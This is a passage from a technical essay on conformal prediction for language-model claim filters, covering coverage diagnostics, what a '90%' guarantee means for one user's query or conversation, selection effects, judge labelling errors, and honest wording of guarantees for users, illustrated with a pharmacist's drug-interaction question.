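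Kiyani and colleagues use the whole calibration set for both jobs and limit memorisation by restricting the classifier. Their guarantee is therefore approximate. It bounds the average squared coverage error with high probability, but the bound is very loose. With eight groups, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, one of its terms alone is nearly 5, although the squared error cannot exceed 0.81 at a 90% target. They choose the number of groups by holding out a fifth of the calibration data, but then refit on all of it.

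Zhang and Candès keep an exact guarantee without splitting the data. As in the regression of Gibbs and colleagues, they try each possible outcome for the new input and refit the clusters with that outcome included, so the new input affects the clusters just as the calibration inputs do. Coverage is then at least 1−α given the randomly drawn labels. They still use other data to choose the number of patterns and the number of draws.

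Less obvious choices raise the same problem. Liu and Wu found the theoretical rule for stopping their patching loop too cautious, so they used the calibration set to decide when to stop. An operator who tries ten difficulty measures and keeps the one with the most even coverage has also made a selection, and needs fresh prompts to measure how even that coverage is.

### Tests for failures nobody named

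An operator can also search the test results for regions with low coverage. Worst-slab coverage, which Plassier and colleagues used to test their rescaled scores, is the lowest coverage found across slabs in many directions.

Searching for the group with the worst coverage biases the measured coverage downward. If 20 groups of 100 prompts each all have a true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage will average about 84%, and a slab search examines far more than 20 groups. Finding the worst slab on half the test data and measuring its coverage on the other half removes this bias, but both steps are less precise because each uses only half the data.

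In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) look for uneven coverage by training a classifier to predict, from an input's features, whether the output will be acceptable. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting a 90% chance. If the trained classifier does better on data it was not trained on, coverage is uneven.

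The version they recommend uses only the classifier's judgement of whether coverage at an input is above or below the target. At a 90% target, an input judged "above" scores 0.1 if its output is acceptable and −0.9 if it isn't. An input judged "below" scores the reverse. In the drug example, a classifier that recognised every rare drug would average

0.5 × (0.99 − 0.90) + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.81) = 0.09,

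which is the true average deviation of nine points. One that misjudged a fifth of each half would average 0.054. Apart from sampling error, the result can only understate the problem. Cross-validation lets every test example count without any classifier judging an example it was trained on.

Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. They used 1,500 test points and a 90% target. One set of predictions came from a single threshold, and the other had exactly 90% coverage at every input:

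| Diagnostic | Single threshold | Exactly 90% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation | 9.8 points | 0 |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Average deviation across clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Classifier test | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The slab search falsely detected a coverage failure in the perfect predictions, even with 50,000 test points. The clusters missed the real failure because each one mixed inputs with high and low coverage. Since the slab search can produce false failures, it could account for some of the shortfall in the 80% that Zhang and Candès report for a single threshold. But other methods scored close to 90% on the same measure, so the search can't explain all of it.

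The choice of classifier also affects how much deviation the test detects. On eight real regression datasets, clustering the inputs recovered on average about 34% of the largest deviation that any method found, while LightGBM, a fast decision-tree method, recovered 69%. The test can also distinguish undercoverage from overcoverage, and it works when the target coverage level varies between prompts, as in level-adaptive prediction.

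Braun and colleagues did not try their test on text, but they suggest using an ordinary classifier on embeddings or one designed for text. At 90% coverage, however, 200 labelled answers contain only about 20 failures for the classifier to learn from. A result near zero may therefore mean that coverage is even, that the classifier is weak, or that the features leave out whatever causes the errors. If the test finds a gap, the operator can add a variable to close it, but will then need newly labelled prompts to check that the change worked.

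## What the guarantee means for one person's query

A pharmacist asks a language model whether a patient can take a rarely prescribed heart drug with a common antifungal. The operator has calibrated a claim filter on 100 drug-interaction questions, and the filtered answer appears with the label "90%". That figure is an average over three things: the calibration questions the operator happened to draw, the drug-interaction questions users might send, and the text the model might generate. Fixing them one at a time changes the probability, as these invented figures show:

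| What is already fixed | Probability of no false claim |
|---|---|
| Only the topic and the method | 90% |
| The calibration set too | 87% |
| The question too | 60% |
| The answer too | 0% or 100% |

With 100 calibration questions, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of three points, so coverage of 87% would not be unusual. Cherian and colleagues' guarantee averages over calibration sets. They contrast it with multicalibration, a similar condition from theoretical computer science that applies to the calibration data actually in use.

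The success rate drops to 60% because of this particular question. Answers to questions about common drug pairs succeed more often, which keeps the overall average at the guaranteed level. The operator can't detect the 60% rate without labelling several answers to this same question, and no useful method can rule out a rate this low without further assumptions.

The 60% is an average over the drafts the model might write. As the proof in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes explicit, the prompts together with their sampled answers are exchangeable if the prompts are exchangeable and the model samples its answers independently for each one. A pharmacist who regenerates the answer until it looks useful breaks this exchangeability, because the operator calibrated on first drafts. If the model always writes the same text for the same prompt, and nothing else in the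 filter is random, the probability is either 0% or 100% once the question is fixed.

### A question that belongs to several groups

The pharmacist's question belongs to three groups, because it is about a drug interaction, a rare drug and the heart. Suppose an audit finds no false claims in 90% of filtered answers about drug interactions, 78% of those about rare drugs and 94% of those about the heart. All three figures can be right, but none of them is the probability that the filtered answer to this question has no false claims.

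Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn wrote in 1866 that any single event belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that the frequency of an outcome differs between them. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For a claim filter, that class is often broad because narrow groups have too few labelled examples.

Even when coverage is 90% in every group, it can be much lower for questions that belong to more than one group. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about drug interactions and 1,000 about rare drugs, with 100 questions in both groups. If those 100 fail and all the others succeed, coverage is 90% in each group but zero for the shared questions, such as the pharmacist's.

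Users sometimes can't tell whether they belong to the group a guarantee covers. For example, one of Azizi's guarantees for sets of sampled answers covers only questions for which the model sampled a correct answer, and a user who knew that it had would hardly need the guarantee.

### One user's questions

Most people send more than one question, and their questions are not a random sample of everyone's. The invented filter described earlier has 90% coverage overall but only 45% on rare topics. A user with a typical mix who asks 40 questions can expect four answers with a false claim, while a specialist who asks 40 questions about rare topics can expect 22. Holding coverage at 90% for rare topics would help, but the specialist's coverage could still be below 90% if their questions are harder than other people's on the same topics.

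Even a user whose true coverage is exactly 90% may see a different rate. There is about a 13% chance that four or more of 20 independent answers contain a false claim. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly notes that measured coverage within clusters of questions fluctuates around the target even if the guarantee holds.

Questions in a conversation also depend on one another, because the model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far and the user's next message depends on that reply (*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, 2026). Consecutive turns therefore carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If the failures of any two answers in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 answers from 100 ten-turn conversations measure the failure rate about as precisely as 270 independent answers.

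Nor does 90% coverage for each answer determine how often a whole conversation is free of false claims. With ten answers per conversation, the share of error-free conversations could be:

- 90%, if the failures all fall in the same tenth of conversations
- 35%, if failures are independent
- zero, if every conversation contains exactly one failure

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy at each turn number, and proves that the two then match over all turns together. Confidence could match accuracy over all turns but still be too low for first answers and too high for fifth answers. A claim filter could also treat each turn number as a group, but its guarantee for fifth answers would still average over different people's conversations.

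Another option is to calibrate on whole conversations. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) does this for a system that predicts emotions in dialogue and may abstain. It assumes that the dialogues are exchangeable, but not that the turns within them are. Calibrating on whole dialogues makes the sample smaller. One of the paper's test collections had only 68 usable dialogues, which made the confidence intervals wide.

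A claim filter's threshold also affects what users ask next. If the filter deletes the sentence about liver damage, the pharmacist may ask about the liver. Conversations recorded under one threshold may therefore differ from those that would take place under another.

### Guarantees for new and returning users

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in data with repeated observations of the same people. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish predicting for a new person from predicting for someone already in the data.

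For a new user, the simplest of Dunn and colleagues' methods calibrates only on one labelled question picked at random from each earlier user. If the new user resembles a random draw from the same population of users, their question is exchangeable with the calibration questions. Pooling every user's questions doesn't guarantee exchangeability, because one heavy user could supply half of the calibration set. To use more of the data, a second method repeats the random selection many times and combines the results. Dunn and colleagues proved only 1−2α coverage for this method, but *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* later proved 1−α, under the added assumption that the numbers of observations per user are exchangeable.

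Dunn and colleagues tested the methods on the reaction times of 18 sleep-deprived drivers, predicting each driver's times from the other 17. At a 90% target, coverage was 94% with a single selection and 95% with repeated selections. A method whose guarantee holds only as the number of people grows had 87% coverage.

These guarantees average over users, so at a 90% target, up to a third of users could have a failure rate of 30% or more. Second-moment coverage would lower that limit to a ninth by keeping the average squared failure rate at or below α², where α is the target failure rate. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* proves this guarantee for repeated measurements of the same input, and the argument also applies to users if each user's questions are independent draws from that person's own mix of questions. At α = 0.1, it requires at least 99 users with two or more labelled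 questions each.

How much the intervals must widen to meet the stricter condition depends on the score. In simulations with an 80% coverage target, a score that did not account for how the noise varied between inputs required widening the intervals until the average failure rate fell from 20% to 10%. With a score that accounted for this variation, the average failure rate barely changed.

For a returning user, an operator can calibrate on that person's questions alone. This takes at least nine labelled answers at a 90% target, or ten in Dunn and colleagues' version. They use information from other people to make the predictions more precise, but that does not lower the minimum.

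*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* needs fewer labelled questions per user. For a user with four, it would use two to adapt the scores to that user and two for calibration. It then assumes that the user will eventually ask as many questions as a randomly chosen earlier user did, and gives the questions not yet seen infinitely bad scores. The resulting guarantee is still an average over users. It further assumes that the number of questions people ask is unrelated to how hard their questions are, and that each person's questions are independent. Heavy users who ask harder questions would violate the assumption about difficulty, and follow-up questions would violate independence.

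None of these three papers tests its method on generated text. They use simulations, reaction times, a model of a chaotic system and census incomes.

### The answers a user acts on

Users learn nothing from a blank answer, but it counts toward a claim filter's coverage because it contains no false claims. Suppose that of 100 filtered answers, 80 are blank, 10 contain only true claims, and 10 contain a false claim. Coverage is 90%, but half of the non-blank answers contain a false claim. Rehman and Yeh's filter had a milder version of this problem.

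This is a selection effect. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a striking case from drug discovery, in which the prediction sets had a nominal error rate of 1%. Among compounds whose sets contained only the label "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. Their remedy is selection-conditional coverage:

P(acceptable output | the case is selected) ≥ 1−α.

The method calibrates only on a reference set of calibration examples that remain comparable with the new case after selection. To find them, it puts each calibration example in the place of the new case and checks whether the selection rule would still have selected that example. This works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration data.

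The false coverage rate, a common alternative, doesn't help with a single question. Jin and Ren show that with only one question, it reduces to the probability that the case is both selected and wrong. In the example, that probability is 10%, which already meets the target.

Their method needs some care when applied to a claim filter. If the rule selects answers that are not blank after a first filtering, the new threshold will be stricter and may blank some of them. In the example, it might leave content in only eight of the 20 selected answers, with false claims in two. Coverage among the selected answers, including the blank ones, would be 90% (18 of 20), but only 75% of the readable answers (six of eight) would be free of false claims.

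Methods for selective question answering avoid this by limiting the error rate among the answers that the system gives, as Salem and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a related method for language models, LEC, which states the requirement as one expected value. For a claim filter, the corresponding condition would be

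E[1{answer shown} × (1{false claim} − α)] ≤ 0.

A guarantee similar to selection-conditional coverage already exists for language models, but it applies only when the system selects the answers. If the pharmacist relies on answers that confirm her expectations and looks up the rest, the operator doesn't know her selection rule and can't calibrate for it.

### What the labeller calls correct

Mohri and Hashimoto let the operator choose an expert, a crowd worker or an automatic checker to judge correctness. Their guarantee holds for any choice, and it concerns that judge's verdicts. If the judge is an automatic checker, "90%" is the probability that the checker would find no false claim.

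If the judge is worse on rare topics, equal measured coverage can hide unequal true coverage. Suppose measured coverage is 90% for both common and rare drugs. Among the answers that pass, the judge has missed a false claim in 2% of those about common drugs and 15% of those about rare ones. Among the answers that fail, a fifth in each group are actually free of false claims. True coverage is then

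- common drugs: 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 20% = 90.2%
- rare drugs: 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 20% = 78.5%.

Separate thresholds can't fix this, because they equalise only the coverage measured from the judge's verdicts. The judge can also err in the other direction, by rejecting true claims about rare drugs. The filter is then stricter than necessary, so true coverage is higher than measured and users lose correct information.

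*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* compares GPT-4o's automatic labels with human judgments of 40 claims from its eight topics. The labels had an F1 score of 0.898. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds.) In most disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a correct claim as false. This is mildly reassuring, because such mistakes tend to make measured coverage too low.

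The check is too small to compare topics. If the score is an ordinary F1 for one class, it corresponds to exactly five disagreements in 40 claims, so the overall disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27%. If the claims were spread evenly, each topic would have five, and a judge that was wrong on 30% of the claims about a topic would still have a 17% chance of getting all five right. The topics also weren't sorted by obscurity, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o makes more mistakes on little-known subjects. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 15% in two groups of claims, an operator would need expert judgements on about 140 claims from each group.

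Small error rates on claims also add up over an answer. The filter kept an average of 3.7 claims per answer for Mistral 7B. If each label has a 12.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with four claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

### Wording for users

An answer without false claims can still be dangerous. The filter might delete a correct warning against combining the two drugs because its confidence score was low, and leave only accurate background on each drug. The guarantee counts this as a success, so the word "correct" promises too much. Other natural wordings also overstate the guarantee:

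| Wording | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| "This answer has a 90% chance of being correct." | It applies the average for a topic to one answer, and implies that nothing important is missing. |
| "At most one in ten answers you read will contain a false claim." | It assumes that the user asks a typical mix of questions, and ignores the blank answers in the average. |
| "90% reliable on medical questions, including rare drugs." | An average over medical questions sets no such minimum for rare drugs. |
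| "Experts would find no errors in 90% of these answers." | It is unsupported if an automatic checker supplied the labels. |

For a filter calibrated on drug-interaction questions with pharmacists' labels, an operator could truthfully write: "We set this filter so that, on average, at least 90% of its answers to drug-interaction questions like our test questions contain nothing our pharmacists would mark as false. Blank answers count toward that 90%. The rate for your question may be much lower, and the answer may leave out important warnings."

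If the stated probability varies by prompt, the label can describe a band of probabilities, such as "Of the drug-interaction answers we rate between 70% and 80%, we expect 70% to 80% to contain nothing our pharmacists would mark as false." This label is accurate on average if the calibration included that band within that topic.

A count from a separate test may be more useful to the pharmacist, because it can leave out blank answers and focus on rare drugs. With invented figures, it might read: "Pharmacists checked 200 answers that this system displayed about rarely prescribed drugs. They found no false claims in 164. Nobody has checked this answer."
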